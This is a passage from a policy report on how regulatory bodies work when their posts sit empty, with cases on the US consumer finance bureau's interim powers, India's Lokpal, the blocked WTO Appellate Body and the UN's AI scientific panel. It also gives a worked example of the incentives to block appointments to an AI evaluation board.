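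The Secretary generally could not use the new powers. He could not prohibit "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices under the new Act or supervise non-bank companies such as payday lenders and mortgage brokers. Thorson and Coleman based this division on the text of the Act and did not explain why Congress had chosen it.

The Congressional Research Service read the Act much the same way in May 2011, but warned that this reading was "not beyond debate" and that companies might sue. Some old and new powers overlapped. For example, an existing law already allowed the Federal Reserve to ban unfair practices for certain mortgages, so the Secretary could probably do that too, though he probably could not ban them for student loans.

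Geithner delegated his interim authority to Elizabeth Warren, a law professor who joined the Treasury as his special adviser in September 2010, and to other officials. The Treasury told the inspectors general that it had not recorded this delegation in writing and did not have to. The lack of a written record mattered little while Warren's team was hiring and planning, but a bank that received an order after July 2011 might have wanted to check who had authorised it. The energy commission, by contrast, published its 2017 delegation and listed the powers it gave to staff.

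### One bank and one payday lender

Suppose that in October 2011 a bank with $50 billion in assets and a payday loan chain both understate the cost of their loans. The payday chain lends $300 for two weeks and charges $45. It advertises a rate of 15%, but a year has 26 two-week periods, so the annual rate is 390%. The bank leaves a compulsory fee out of the annual rate on its car loans. The 1968 Truth in Lending Act requires both companies to state the annual rate correctly. This duty is self-executing, so it binds them even if the Bureau has no director.

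The Bureau's power to examine large banks comes from the older banking regulators, so staff acting for the Treasury Secretary can inspect the bank's loan files, find the missing fee and take enforcement action.

The same staff cannot examine the payday chain, because federal supervision of payday lenders is one of the new powers. So is the Bureau's power to take enforcement action against them. The Secretary could rewrite the disclosure rules under the Truth in Lending Act, and the payday chain would have to comply, but the Bureau could not check whether it did.

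Other authorities could still act against the chain, because the Federal Trade Commission kept some of its enforcement powers and states have their own laws on payday loans. But without regular examinations, these authorities might learn of the false rate only after customers complained. Meanwhile the chain could keep lending, because it did not need the Bureau's permission.

The missing director would matter much less for a bank with $5 billion in assets, because its existing regulator remained mainly responsible for examining it and the Bureau had only a supporting role.

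Section 1066 therefore kept existing supervision going, but the new supervision Congress had wanted could not yet begin. A similar clause would do little for a new AI regulator that inherited hardly any powers from older agencies. Its interim holder could hire staff and draft plans, but would have little authority over AI companies.

### The senators' letter

In May 2011, 44 of the 47 Republican senators told President Obama in a letter that they would not confirm any director, from either party, until Congress changed the Bureau's structure. American Banker's *Senate GOP Vows Not to Confirm Any CFPB Nominee Without Agency Changes* pointed out that they had more than enough votes to sustain a filibuster. Under the Senate's rules at the time, 41 senators could prevent a final vote on a nominee.

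According to their press release, reproduced in PYMNTS's *44 U.S. Sens. to Obama* (2011), the senators made three demands. The first was to replace the single director with a board. The second was for Congress to set the Bureau's budget each year, because Dodd-Frank let the Bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve. The third was to give banking regulators a check on rules that might cause banks to fail.

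Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, explained their reasons at a hearing that September. The director alone would decide which rules to write, which companies to pursue and how to spend the money. The president could remove the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, not for poor policy choices. A council of financial regulators could overrule the Bureau, but Shelby (2011), in *Statement of Senator Richard C. Shelby*, called this check "simply illusory" because the conditions for using it were so strict. The director would also sit on the council and vote on whether to overturn his own decision. Pincus (2011), a lawyer who testified before the committee, argued that no other federal regulator had such broad and unchecked power over individuals and businesses.

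The committee's Democratic chairman, Johnson (2011), replied in *Statement of Banking Committee Chairman Tim Johnson in Response to Republicans' Threat* that the Bureau already faced more checks than any other financial regulator, and that Republicans wanted to delay the new protections. The Consumer Federation of America cited one such check, the requirement that the Bureau show small businesses its proposed rules before the public saw them. The federation's legislative director, Plunkett (2011), also objected to the tactic, and said in *Statement of Travis Plunkett Regarding Announcement by 44 Senators on Confirmation* that Congress had considered and rejected all these demands the year before.

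Both sides had reasonable arguments about the structure. The Supreme Court later agreed with part of Shelby's complaint, holding in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not protect a single director with so much power from removal at will. In 2024 it upheld the Bureau's funding, which the senators had also objected to. But Plunkett's objection is about whether a minority in one chamber should be able to reopen a law by refusing to fill a post the law created. Obama could not end the dispute by choosing a more acceptable candidate, because the senators objected to the office itself.

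The division of powers in section 1066 affected how much each side could gain by waiting. Without a director, payday lenders and other non-banks escaped the Bureau's supervision, so the Bureau's opponents gained from every month of delay, but they could not stop its work on large banks. If the Secretary had held all the powers, blocking a director would have achieved less, but the president would also have had less reason to nominate one.

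Some House Republicans wanted to remove the interim arrangement. A House committee voted 32 to 26 to approve H.R. 1667, which would have barred the Bureau from using its powers until the Senate confirmed a director. Combined with the senators' refusal, the bill would have allowed 41 senators to prevent the Bureau from using those powers. It never became law.

### Cordray's two appointments

In July 2011 Obama nominated Richard Cordray instead of Warren. Cordray was a former attorney general of Ohio and then the Bureau's head of enforcement. Levitin (2011), a law professor, urged the Senate to confirm him quickly so that the Bureau could use its full powers. In December a majority of senators voted to end the debate on Cordray, but fewer than the 60 needed.

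The day after the senators published their letter, the consumer group Public Citizen, which supported the Bureau, called for a recess appointment to bypass the Senate if it blocked Warren (Arkush, 2011, in *After Senate Republican Retreat on Elizabeth Warren, President Should Nominate Her Immediately*). On 4 January 2012 Obama made recess appointments of Cordray and the three labour board members. The Supreme Court later held the board members' appointments invalid.

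The Bureau began supervising non-bank lenders the next day. It had been without a director for about five and a half months since the handover. The Congressional Research Service had expected a recess appointee to hold all the director's powers, but section 1066 left some doubt because it refers to a Senate-confirmed director.

A federal appeals court ruled against the labour board appointments in January 2013, and Republican senators argued that the ruling applied equally to Cordray, whom Obama had just nominated again. On 1 February, 43 senators repeated their refusal and their three demands, according to *McConnell, 42 Senators Demand Accountability and Transparency* (2013), from Mitch McConnell's office.

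The Senate confirmed Cordray on 16 July 2013. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the confirmation as part of a larger compromise. Republicans agreed to allow votes on several of Obama's nominees, and Democrats dropped a threat to change the filibuster rules. The senators had obtained none of their three changes to the Bureau.

Section 1066 expired with that vote and did not cover later vacancies. When Cordray resigned in November 2017, his deputy, Leandra English, claimed the post under a different clause of Dodd-Frank, while President Trump named his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, as acting director. A federal judge refused to install English, and Mulvaney ran the Bureau until the Senate confirmed a new director in December 2018.

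### The ratification and Chance Gordon's case

Cordray had made decisions for 18 months under a doubtful appointment. On 30 August 2013, about six weeks after his confirmation, he published a short notice of ratification. He wrote that he believed his earlier actions had been lawful but would "affirm and ratify any and all actions" from that period to avoid uncertainty. The Supreme Court ruled on the labour board appointments ten months later.

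The notice covered lawsuits as well as major rules. In January 2013, for example, the Bureau had issued final rules that required lenders to check whether borrowers could repay their mortgages. The Federal Reserve's 2011 proposal had covered the same subject. The Treasury Secretary could probably have issued those rules himself under section 1066.

Chance Gordon, a California lawyer, challenged the Bureau's authority to sue him. He charged struggling homeowners for help reducing their mortgage payments. His marketing partner sent out letters headed "Notice of HUD Rights", which looked as if they came from the federal housing department. The Bureau sued both men in July 2012. A district court froze Gordon's assets and, in June 2013, ordered him to pay about $11.4 million. The district court case began and ended before the Senate confirmed Cordray.

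In April 2016 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one against Gordon on this issue in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Gordon*. The majority first had to decide whether it could hear the case, because a plaintiff must normally have suffered a personal injury. The executive branch is exempt from that requirement when it enforces federal law. The majority held that the Bureau was part of the executive branch even while its director's appointment was invalid, so the exemption applied.

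The majority then applied the law of agency, which governs when one person can act for another, to the ratification. Under the stricter version of the rule, a principal can ratify an act only if it could have authorised the act both when it took place and when it was ratified. The judges treated the Bureau as the principal and Cordray as its agent. In 2010 Congress had given the Bureau the power to sue, so it met the first condition. By August 2013 it had a valid director, so it also met the second.

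Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented, arguing that Congress cannot give an agency executive power just by creating it. In her view, a validly appointed officer must hold that power, and in July 2012 the Bureau had no such officer. She would have dismissed the case. Her argument has some force, because the majority's approach lets an agency bring lawsuits for a long time with nobody validly in charge if a proper director later approves them. But under her approach, Gordon's customers could have lost their compensation because of a dispute between the president and the Senate that was unrelated to how he had treated them.

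Section 1066 would probably not have saved the suit. The Senate had not confirmed Cordray in July 2012, so under the section's wording the Treasury Secretary still held the interim powers. But Gordon was not a bank, and several of the claims against him relied on the new ban on deceptive practices, which the Secretary could not enforce.

Critics also objected that Cordray had not reviewed his earlier decisions. The Cato Institute called his notice "perfunctory" in a brief to the Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit relied on an earlier case in which another appeals court had accepted the Federal Election Commission's renewed approval of a lawsuit, even if it was only a rubber stamp. The labour board had taken more care, deciding its contested cases again one by one. Approval without a fresh review is easier to defend for lawsuits than for an agency's own judgments, because an independent court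 had examined the evidence against Gordon.

The appeals court upheld a three-year ban on Gordon's mortgage relief work. It told the district court to reconsider the $11.4 million because the sum might include fees he had earned before the relevant rules took effect, an issue unrelated to Cordray's appointment. On 26 June 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had supported Gordon's petition. The decision therefore stood, but the Supreme Court had not endorsed its reasoning, so a court elsewhere in the country could still take Ikuta's view.

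### India's Lokpal, with nobody to stand in

India's parliament created a national anti-corruption ombudsman, the Lokpal, without naming an interim holder. The Lokpal was to examine complaints against ministers, members of parliament, officials and, under certain conditions, the prime minister. The law took effect in January 2014, but the first members did not take office until March 2019.

A five-person committee selects the Lokpal's members. According to The Hindu, it consists of the prime minister, the Speaker of the lower house, the Leader of the Opposition, the Chief Justice and an eminent jurist chosen by the other four. After the May 2014 election there was no recognised Leader of the Opposition, because by convention a party needed a tenth of the lower house's 543 seats to claim the title, and Congress, the largest opposition party, had won only 44.

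The government proposed amending the law to let the leader of the largest opposition party take the seat. The amendment would also have stated expressly that a member's absence did not invalidate the committee's recommendations, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Common Cause v. Union of India*. Parliament did not pass the amendment, and the government argued in court that the committee could not be formed until it did.

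Common Cause, a campaign group, asked the Supreme Court to order the appointments. Its lawyer, Shanti Bhushan, accused the government of delaying because it no longer had honest intentions, according to DNA's *Supreme Court directs Centre to set up Lokpal without Leader of Opposition*. Mukul Rohatgi, the attorney general, replied that Mallikarjun Kharge led the main opposition party in the house but lacked the official status the law required.

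On 27 April 2017 the court rejected the government's argument and called the law "an eminently workable piece of legislation". The Act already provided that a vacancy on the selection committee did not invalidate an appointment, so the remaining members could choose the jurist and continue without a Leader of the Opposition. The court saw the amendment as an attempt to improve the law and not as a reason to suspend the law.

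The ruling removed the legal excuse but set no deadline, and the government took almost two more years to make the appointments. It invited Kharge to the committee's meetings as a guest without a vote, and he refused to attend. Rohatgi, who had left office, joined the committee as its eminent jurist in 2018. In January 2019 the Supreme Court asked the panel drawing up the list of candidates to finish by the end of February. In March the president appointed Pinaki Chandra Ghose, a retired Supreme Court judge, as the first chairperson, along with eight other members.

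Nayak (2017), in *Establishing Lokpal*, called the government's technical difficulties an excuse but also expected the court's solution to create lasting problems. A committee without an opposition member loses the person with the strongest reason to question the government's candidates. Parliament could have avoided this by naming a substitute in the original law, such as the leader of the largest opposition party.

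Until 2019 nobody could use the Lokpal's powers. The police and the Central Bureau of Investigation could still investigate corruption, but the government had considerable influence over the Bureau, and the Lokpal, as an independent ombudsman, was meant to make such investigations less dependent on the government. Whereas the US president wanted the new regulator and a minority of senators resisted it, the Indian government itself had to start the appointments to a body that could investigate its own ministers.

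A minister such as the Treasury Secretary would have been a poor interim holder of the Lokpal's powers, because he or she would have handled complaints about colleagues. The existing Central Vigilance Commission, which oversees corruption inquiries into federal officials, would have been more independent, although the prime minister sits on the committee that selects its members, as he does for the Lokpal.

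## International appointments: the WTO Appellate Body and the UN scientific panel on AI

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a single government can block an appointment by objecting. The United States has done this so consistently that the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. The United States also opposed the United Nations' scientific panel on AI in 2026, but the UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and it appointed all 40 members.

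### Seven judges and a consensus rule

A government that believes another has broken trade rules can ask the WTO for a panel, usually of three experts, to examine the complaint. Either side may appeal the panel's legal conclusions to the Appellate Body. Under Article 17 of the WTO's dispute rules, this body has seven members, three of whom hear each case. Each member serves a four-year term, and WTO governments may reappoint them once.

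All the member governments sit together as the Dispute Settlement Body, which appoints the Appellate Body's judges and adopts rulings. It adopts a ruling unless every government at the meeting, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the loser cannot block it. Appointments, by contrast, require consensus, meaning that no government present formally objects, under Article 2.4, which *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* (2025) quotes. Appointing a judge therefore requires the acquiescence of up to 166 members, while appointing the European Data Protection Supervisor requires the agreement of two institutions.

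Under WTO rules, vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", but there is no procedure for filling them if a government objects. The rules also do not provide for acting judges or allow a judge to stay until a successor arrives.

The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of some Appellate Body judges, but WTO governments later filled those seats by consensus. The first Trump administration blocked appointments as terms expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (2021). Two terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge, whose term ended in November 2020.

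### What the United States objects to

The main American complaint is that the Appellate Body's judges made law. Under the WTO's dispute rules, rulings cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations in the trade agreements. In October 2026 the United States told the other governments that it had identified 56 examples of the judges doing so between 2000 and 2019.

The best-known example is a long dispute over dumping, the sale of goods abroad below their normal value. Suppose a foreign steelmaker charges $100 a tonne at home. It sells one tonne in the United States for $90 and another for $110. The average is $100, so there is no dumping overall. Under a method called zeroing, American officials counted the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero instead of minus $10. This gave $10 of dumping on sales of $200, or 5%, and they could impose a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly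 ruled against zeroing. The United States replied that it had never agreed to give up the method and that the WTO's anti-dumping agreement did not mention it.

Other objections were procedural. The judges often missed their 90-day deadline for deciding an appeal. They also finished cases after their terms had ended, which the tribunal's own working procedures allowed for any appeal already assigned to them. The United States argued that only the governments could decide who was a judge, and that a person whose term had expired was no longer one.

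Article 17 gives both sides some support. It limits judges to four-year terms but lets the tribunal draw up its own working procedures. Replacing a judge halfway through a case would also have caused further delay. Judges of the International Court of Justice also finish their cases after their terms end, but governments wrote that rule into the court's founding statute. The WTO's judges had in effect given themselves a limited holdover, which made it easier to attack.

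The blockage made this problem worse. With fewer judges, cases took longer, so more judges reached the end of their terms with work unfinished. Two judges whose terms ended in December 2019 used the disputed rule to complete the tribunal's last appeals, which ended in June 2020.

In 2019 other governments offered a compromise that would have let departing judges finish an appeal only if its hearing had already taken place. The United States did not accept it, which suggests that it objected less to judges serving past their terms than to the content of the rulings.

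Later US administrations continued to block appointments. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) said in its *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) that American concerns had "persisted across U.S. Administrations". On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that governments start filling the seats, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It did not accept that the Appellate Body should operate fully while governments were still discussing reform.

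### An appeal that nobody can hear

A dispute between China and the United States shows how the empty Appellate Body affects a government that wins its case. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offers clean-energy projects a larger tax credit if they use enough American-made materials. China complained, and on 30 January 2026 a panel found that the larger credit broke three WTO agreements, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026).

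Without an appeal, the governments would have had to adopt the ruling within 60 days, by 31 March. The United States would then have had to say how it intended to comply, and would have had a reasonable period, normally no more than 15 months, to make the changes. If it had kept the bonuses after that, China could have asked for permission to retaliate, for example with higher tariffs on American goods.

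The United States appealed instead. Under Article 16.4, the governments may not consider a ruling for adoption until the appeal is complete, and this appeal cannot begin. The ruling therefore does not bind the United States, which faces no deadline to comply, and China cannot obtain the WTO's permission to retaliate. The default is permissive, because the losing country may keep the disputed measure for as long as the tribunal has no judges.

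At the meeting on 24 February where governments discussed this appeal, the United States blocked the appointment of judges for the 95th time (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). The EU acknowledged that governments have a right to appeal but said that using it now amounted to "effectively blocking this dispute" (European Union, *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026*, 2026).

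The EU has also appealed to the empty tribunal. Indonesia did so first, after losing a case about its restrictions on raw material exports, although the EU had offered arbitration. When the EU lost a case to Indonesia over duties on stainless steel, it appealed on 21 November 2025, arguing that the panel had made serious legal errors and that the right to a working appeal had to benefit both sides. That is a fair complaint about Indonesia's conduct, but the EU's appeal left a second dispute unresolved.

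Trade lawyers call these "appeals into the void", and published counts of them differ. The director of the WTO's legal affairs division put the total at 25 in September 2026, including four in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). But the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) shows appeals in 25 disputes already pending at the end of 2022, and a Wikipedia article, *Appellate Body*, gives 32 by April 2025. The other two counts may include appeals filed before December 2019 that the judges never finished, in which case the director's 25 could be the number filed since then.

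Many losing governments do not appeal. In the two years to March 2026, WTO members adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves. Some parties agree to delay. China and Türkiye, for example, have repeatedly asked other members to postpone considering a report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, most recently until 17 December 2026, while they seek a settlement. Governments also still bring new disputes, filing 13 in 2025, up from ten in 2024 (MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026)).

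The Appellate Body's old rulings have also kept much of their influence. Panels still treat them as a starting point, according to IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. By emptying the tribunal, the United States prevented new interpretations that it might dislike but left the existing ones in place.

### Arbitration among those who agree

The EU and other WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), and notified it to the WTO on 30 April 2020 (European Commission's *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective* (2020)). They did not need American consent because Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules already allowed any two members to settle a dispute by arbitration if both agreed. The participants promised in advance to use arbitration for appeals between them while the Appellate Body could not hear cases.

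The procedure bypasses the vacant Appellate Body. After the panel finishes its report but before it circulates the report to all members, a party that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work. That party then appeals to three arbitrators, who normally have 90 days to decide. Their award binds both parties without a vote by the other governments, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply. If neither party appeals, the governments adopt the panel's report in the ordinary way.

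Each participant could propose a candidate for the pool of arbitrators. They agreed on ten people, and the arrangement became operational in the summer of 2020, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO interim appellate system operational as members name arbitrators*. Three of the ten hear each appeal, selected by rotation, as at the Appellate Body, so the parties cannot choose arbitrators to suit a particular case.

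If Canada had offered the same tax bonuses as the United States, China's victory would have been worth more, because Canada and China both belong to the arrangement. Canada could still have appealed, but arbitrators would have heard the case and could have reached a binding decision within months. Canada agreed to this process in 2020, long before either government could have known who would win.

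By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 members, including new members Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. That total counts the EU and each of its 27 member states separately. A month earlier, when there were 58 members, the EU estimated that they accounted for close to 60% of world trade. The United States and Indonesia have not joined.

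Arbitrators had decided only two appeals under the arrangement by March 2026. In the first, in December 2022, they largely upheld a panel's findings against Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The award was binding, but the dispute was still under the WTO's surveillance more than three years later. The EU nevertheless welcomed Colombia's efforts to comply.

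In the second, decided in July 2025, the arbitrators sided with the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. The panel had rejected the EU's main argument, so the result depended on having someone to hear the appeal.

Two governments can also agree to arbitrate appeals in a single dispute. Türkiye did not belong to the arrangement, but it made such an agreement with the EU for a case about Turkish rules on pharmaceuticals, and arbitrators decided the appeal in 2022. In two other disputes, over EU steel safeguards and Costa Rican restrictions on avocados, the parties agreed to arbitrate any appeal but neither side appealed, according to *Appeals after the Appellate Body*.

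The WTO's director-general argues that the arrangement is more valuable than its two awards suggest, because its real success is that participants have promised not to appeal into the void against each other. The avocado case fits her argument. But governments that joined voluntarily were probably already more willing to accept adverse rulings, so it's hard to tell how much the promise changed their behaviour.

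The substitute's main limit is that it works only between governments that have agreed to be bound by it. The EU could not take Indonesia to the arbitrators, nor could China use them to challenge the tax credits of the United States, the government that caused the gap.

### The EU's countermeasures law

In February 2021 the EU amended its regulation on enforcing trade agreements so that it could act against governments that refuse to arbitrate. The Commission had proposed the amendment in 2019 (*Let's Go to Arbitration*, Kluwer Regulating for Globalization Blog, 2020). It allows the EU to impose countermeasures, such as higher tariffs, if three conditions hold: a WTO panel has upheld an EU complaint at least in part, an appeal cannot be completed because the Appellate Body is not working, and the other country has not agreed to arbitration under Article 25.

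Suppose the EU wins a case over an export ban that costs its companies €200 million a year, and the losing country appeals to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The EU could first offer arbitration. If the country refused, the EU could impose tariffs designed to have a comparable effect on that country's exports. Because of this threat, the losing government can no longer expect to keep the ban without consequences.

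The law is controversial because WTO rules normally require governments to get permission before they retaliate. The EU relies on general international law, under which a state may respond proportionately to another state's breach. A government facing retaliation could answer that no final ruling had established a breach and that an ordinary appeal might have reversed the panel.

The Commission has moved cautiously. In 2023 it consulted businesses about using the law against Indonesia over restrictions on nickel exports, but no countermeasure is known to have followed. The EU's own appeal in the steel case makes the law harder to defend, because Indonesia could claim the same right against the EU. Smaller economies would gain little from copying the law, since tariffs imposed by a country like Costa Rica would have little effect on the United States.

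### A panel appointed by majority vote

The UN chose a different appointment rule for its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution on 26 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*), without a vote. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*.

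A June 2025 draft of the resolution asked the secretary-general to publish an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint (UN (2025)). Governments and others could nominate people. The actual selection followed much the same process. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital office and UNESCO independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

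The United States asked for a recorded vote when the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026. Its representative called the panel and a related forum for governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to two (UN (2026); AP (2026)). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (UN (2026)). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

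Under the WTO's rule, the American objection alone would have left all 40 seats empty. But the closed list required governments to take a position on all 40 people together. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one expert nominated by Russia who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank. It could not vote against that expert alone, so it abstained on the whole list. The procedure also gives the secretary-general great influence, because the Assembly can appoint nobody until he presents a list.

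### What a majority cannot secure

The vote gave the panel its members but could not make the United States cooperate with them. US cooperation matters because most of the leading AI developers are American. The panel's job is to publish an annual report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It cannot demand a company's internal test results, inspect a model, or order anyone to change one. If the US government or American companies decline to share unpublished evidence, the panel has to rely on the evidence available to outsiders.

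That would weaken its reports without stopping them, because the experts can read published research and draft conclusions without any government's permission. Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they will use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Clear procedures would make it harder for a government to dismiss an unwelcome finding as political, though it could still ignore the finding.

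A trade tribunal depends more heavily on the objector. The United States has brought 124 WTO complaints, more than any other member, and is also a frequent defendant. The WTO's founding agreement lets governments vote on many matters when they cannot reach consensus, but not on decisions of the Dispute Settlement Body. If governments could have voted on judges, the 132 members behind the Colombian proposal would have won easily. The United States might then have refused to obey judges appointed against its will. Even so, the winning side in a dispute would have had an adopted ruling and a legal route to retaliation, both of which China now lacks.

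Majority voting also does not protect the panel from late appointments. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. António Guterres, who drew up the first list, leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor will have to prepare the next one. If that list is late and the Assembly doesn't extend the current terms, the panel will lose all its members on the same day. The WTO's founders kept the first seven judges' terms from all ending at once by giving three of them shorter terms. Staggered terms slowed the Appellate Body's decline after 2017 but could not prevent it while one government refused every replacement.

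## What the cases have in common and where they differ

One government could keep the WTO's tribunal empty but could not stop the UN from appointing its AI panel. The table shows who could cause each of the main gaps described so far, and what followed. "Nobody" means no one could use the missing body's own powers, although other authorities may have had related powers.

| Body | Cause of the gap | Who could cause it | Who held which powers | Time limit | Regulated activity | Later validity |
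|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI authorities in the EU | Governments did not finish naming them | Each government | Nobody in some states; in Ireland existing regulators, with a minister coordinating | None | AI systems stayed on sale | No known challenge |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Parliament and Council disagreed | Either institution | The Supervisor, all powers | None | EU institutions stayed under supervision | No known challenge |
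| US AI testing center | Two directors left | The administration, or a director who resigned | Head of the parent agency, all powers | None | Developers could release models | Little to challenge |
| US privacy board, from 2025 | Dismissals | The president | One member and staff, existing projects | None for the staff | Surveillance continued | Lawsuit over the dismissals still open |
| US labour board, 2008–10 | Expired appointments | President or Senate | Two members, all powers | None | Existing labour law still applied | Supreme Court rejected the two members' authority |
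| US labour board, 2025 | A dismissal and an expired term | The president | Regional directors, union elections | None | Elections continued, final orders waited | Board upheld the delegation, as courts had before |
| US energy commission, 2017 | A resignation | Any of the three commissioners | Staff, mostly provisional decisions | 14 days after the quorum returned | New rates took effect, new pipelines waited | No known ruling against it |
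| US employment appeals board, 2017–22 | Unfilled seats | President or Senate | Administrative judges, first rulings | None | Dismissals took effect, appeals waited | First rulings stood unless a party sought review |
| US nuclear weapons safety board, from 2025 | A retirement, then an expired term | President or Senate | Acting chair with one colleague, recommendations | One year | Sites kept operating | No known challenge |
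| US Chemical Safety Board, 2020–22 | Unfilled seats | President or Senate | One member, all powers | None | Plants kept operating | No known ruling |
| US consumer finance bureau, 2011–12 | Senators refused any director | 41 senators | Treasury Secretary, inherited powers | Until the Senate confirmed a director | Large banks faced examination, payday lenders did not | Appeals court accepted a later director's ratification |
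| India's Lokpal | No appointments for five years | The government | Nobody | None | Police could still investigate | Nothing to review |
| WTO Appellate Body | The United States blocked judges | Any member government | Arbitrators, for governments that agreed | Until the tribunal can hear appeals | Losing governments could keep disputed measures | Awards bind the parties |

Most of the companies, agencies and governments in the table could carry on as before. Those that needed a new permission, such as the pipeline developers, had to wait. The gaps were often hardest on people who wanted to complain, because nobody could decide their cases.

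The Supreme Court has rejected only one of these arrangements, the labour board's two-member group, which issued final decisions with too few members. Courts were more willing to accept provisional decisions that a full board could later change. "No known challenge" is weaker evidence that an arrangement is valid, because nobody has much reason to sue over a voluntary test or a non-binding safety report.

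Only the nuclear weapons board's interim powers had a fixed end date that applied whether or not anyone had filled the seats, and those powers ended while the seats were still empty.

### When blocking pays

A party that can veto appointments has a reason to do so when it prefers the default outcome to the decision it expects from a working board, and the preference is strong enough to outweigh the political damage from blocking.

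Suppose a new AI evaluation board must decide whether a company may release a model, and everyone expects a 70% chance of approval. If the company releases the model, a senator allied with the developer gains 100 points and a senator who opposes deployment loses 100. If the company cannot release it, both get zero. Either senator can block appointments to the board, but would lose 10 points through bad publicity and lost favours.

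| | Working board | Blocked board, permissive default | Blocked board, prohibitive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's ally | 70 | 90 | −10 |
| Opponent of deployment | −70 | −110 | −10 |

Changing the default moves the incentive to block the board from one side to the other. Under a permissive default, the ally gains 20 points by blocking the board, while the opponent would lose 40. Under a prohibitive default, the opponent gains 60, while the ally would lose 80.

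The strength of the incentive depends on how the board is likely to decide. If it approved 95% of models, the ally could expect 95 points from a working board and would not give that up for 90. The opponent would have even more reason to block under a prohibitive default.

A default between the two extremes could discourage both senators from blocking. Suppose that without a board the company may release the model only to a limited group of customers, which is worth 70 points to the ally and −70 to the opponent. Blocking would leave the ally with 60 and the opponent with −80, so both would prefer a working board. With these numbers, neither gains from blocking as long as the default is worth between 60 and 80 points to the ally and the opponent loses the same number.

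Drafters would find it hard to hit that range. The two senators may disagree about how the board would vote and may value a limited release differently. If the opponent counted a limited release as only −40, he would still block.

Those who block appointments may also want something other than the default. The 44 Republican senators who refused to confirm a director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wanted Congress to restructure the bureau. The hope of winning such a concession makes blocking more attractive under either default.

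### Do presidents leave posts empty on purpose?

Research on US presidents gives this reasoning some support. In *Control without Confirmation*, Kinane (2021) collected data on vacancies in 15 executive departments from 1977 to 2016. She argues that presidents choose between nominating someone, installing an interim appointee and leaving the post empty, depending on what they want the agency to do.

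An earlier draft, Kinane's *Control without Confirmation* (2019), sets out the model, in which the president moves first by leaving the post empty or filling it with an interim appointee. If the president nominates nobody, or the Senate rejects the nominee, the post stays that way. A president who wants an agency to do more should therefore prefer an interim appointee, who can start work without the Senate's approval, while one who wants it to do less may prefer an empty post.

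The data support the first prediction better than the second. Interim appointees were more common in posts with a large capacity to carry out a president's plans for expansion. But a research review by O'Connell (2025), a law professor at Stanford, reports that the link between empty posts and presidents who wanted to shrink an agency appeared only before the 1998 Vacancies Act. She adds that even when a post has no confirmed or acting official, somebody lower down often performs its duties under a delegation.

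Commissions may fit the second prediction better, although Kinane's data do not cover them. A president usually cannot appoint acting commissioners, so leaving enough seats empty prevents the commission from voting. Kinane's draft makes the same point about commissions that need a quorum.

Presidents of both parties rely on acting officials. Acting officials ran cabinet departments for about 10% of the days in Trump's first term and more than 7% under Biden, compared with less than 3% under each of the two presidents before Trump. *Actings* (O'Connell 2020) argues that acting officials can steady the government during crises and transitions, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

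It is hard to tell how well acting officials do the job. Agencies with vacancies at the top tend to issue fewer rules, but the vacancies may not be the cause. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, do work that is closer to that of an AI oversight body. In a GAO survey, all but one of the acting inspectors general said their temporary status did not affect their office's work, but a quarter of employees reported a negative effect.

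### Waste bans that needed no decision

The main precedent for a prohibitive default is an American law, the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 8 November 1984. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write its basic hazardous waste rules by April 1978, but the agency issued them between 1980 and 1983, some under court order. In the amendments, Congress set new deadlines and attached to some of them a provision, which lawyers call a "hammer", that would penalize industry if the agency missed them.

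The best-known hammers concerned the disposal of waste in landfills, ponds and deep wells. According to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the bans would take effect in stages:

| Date | Waste | If the EPA had not acted |
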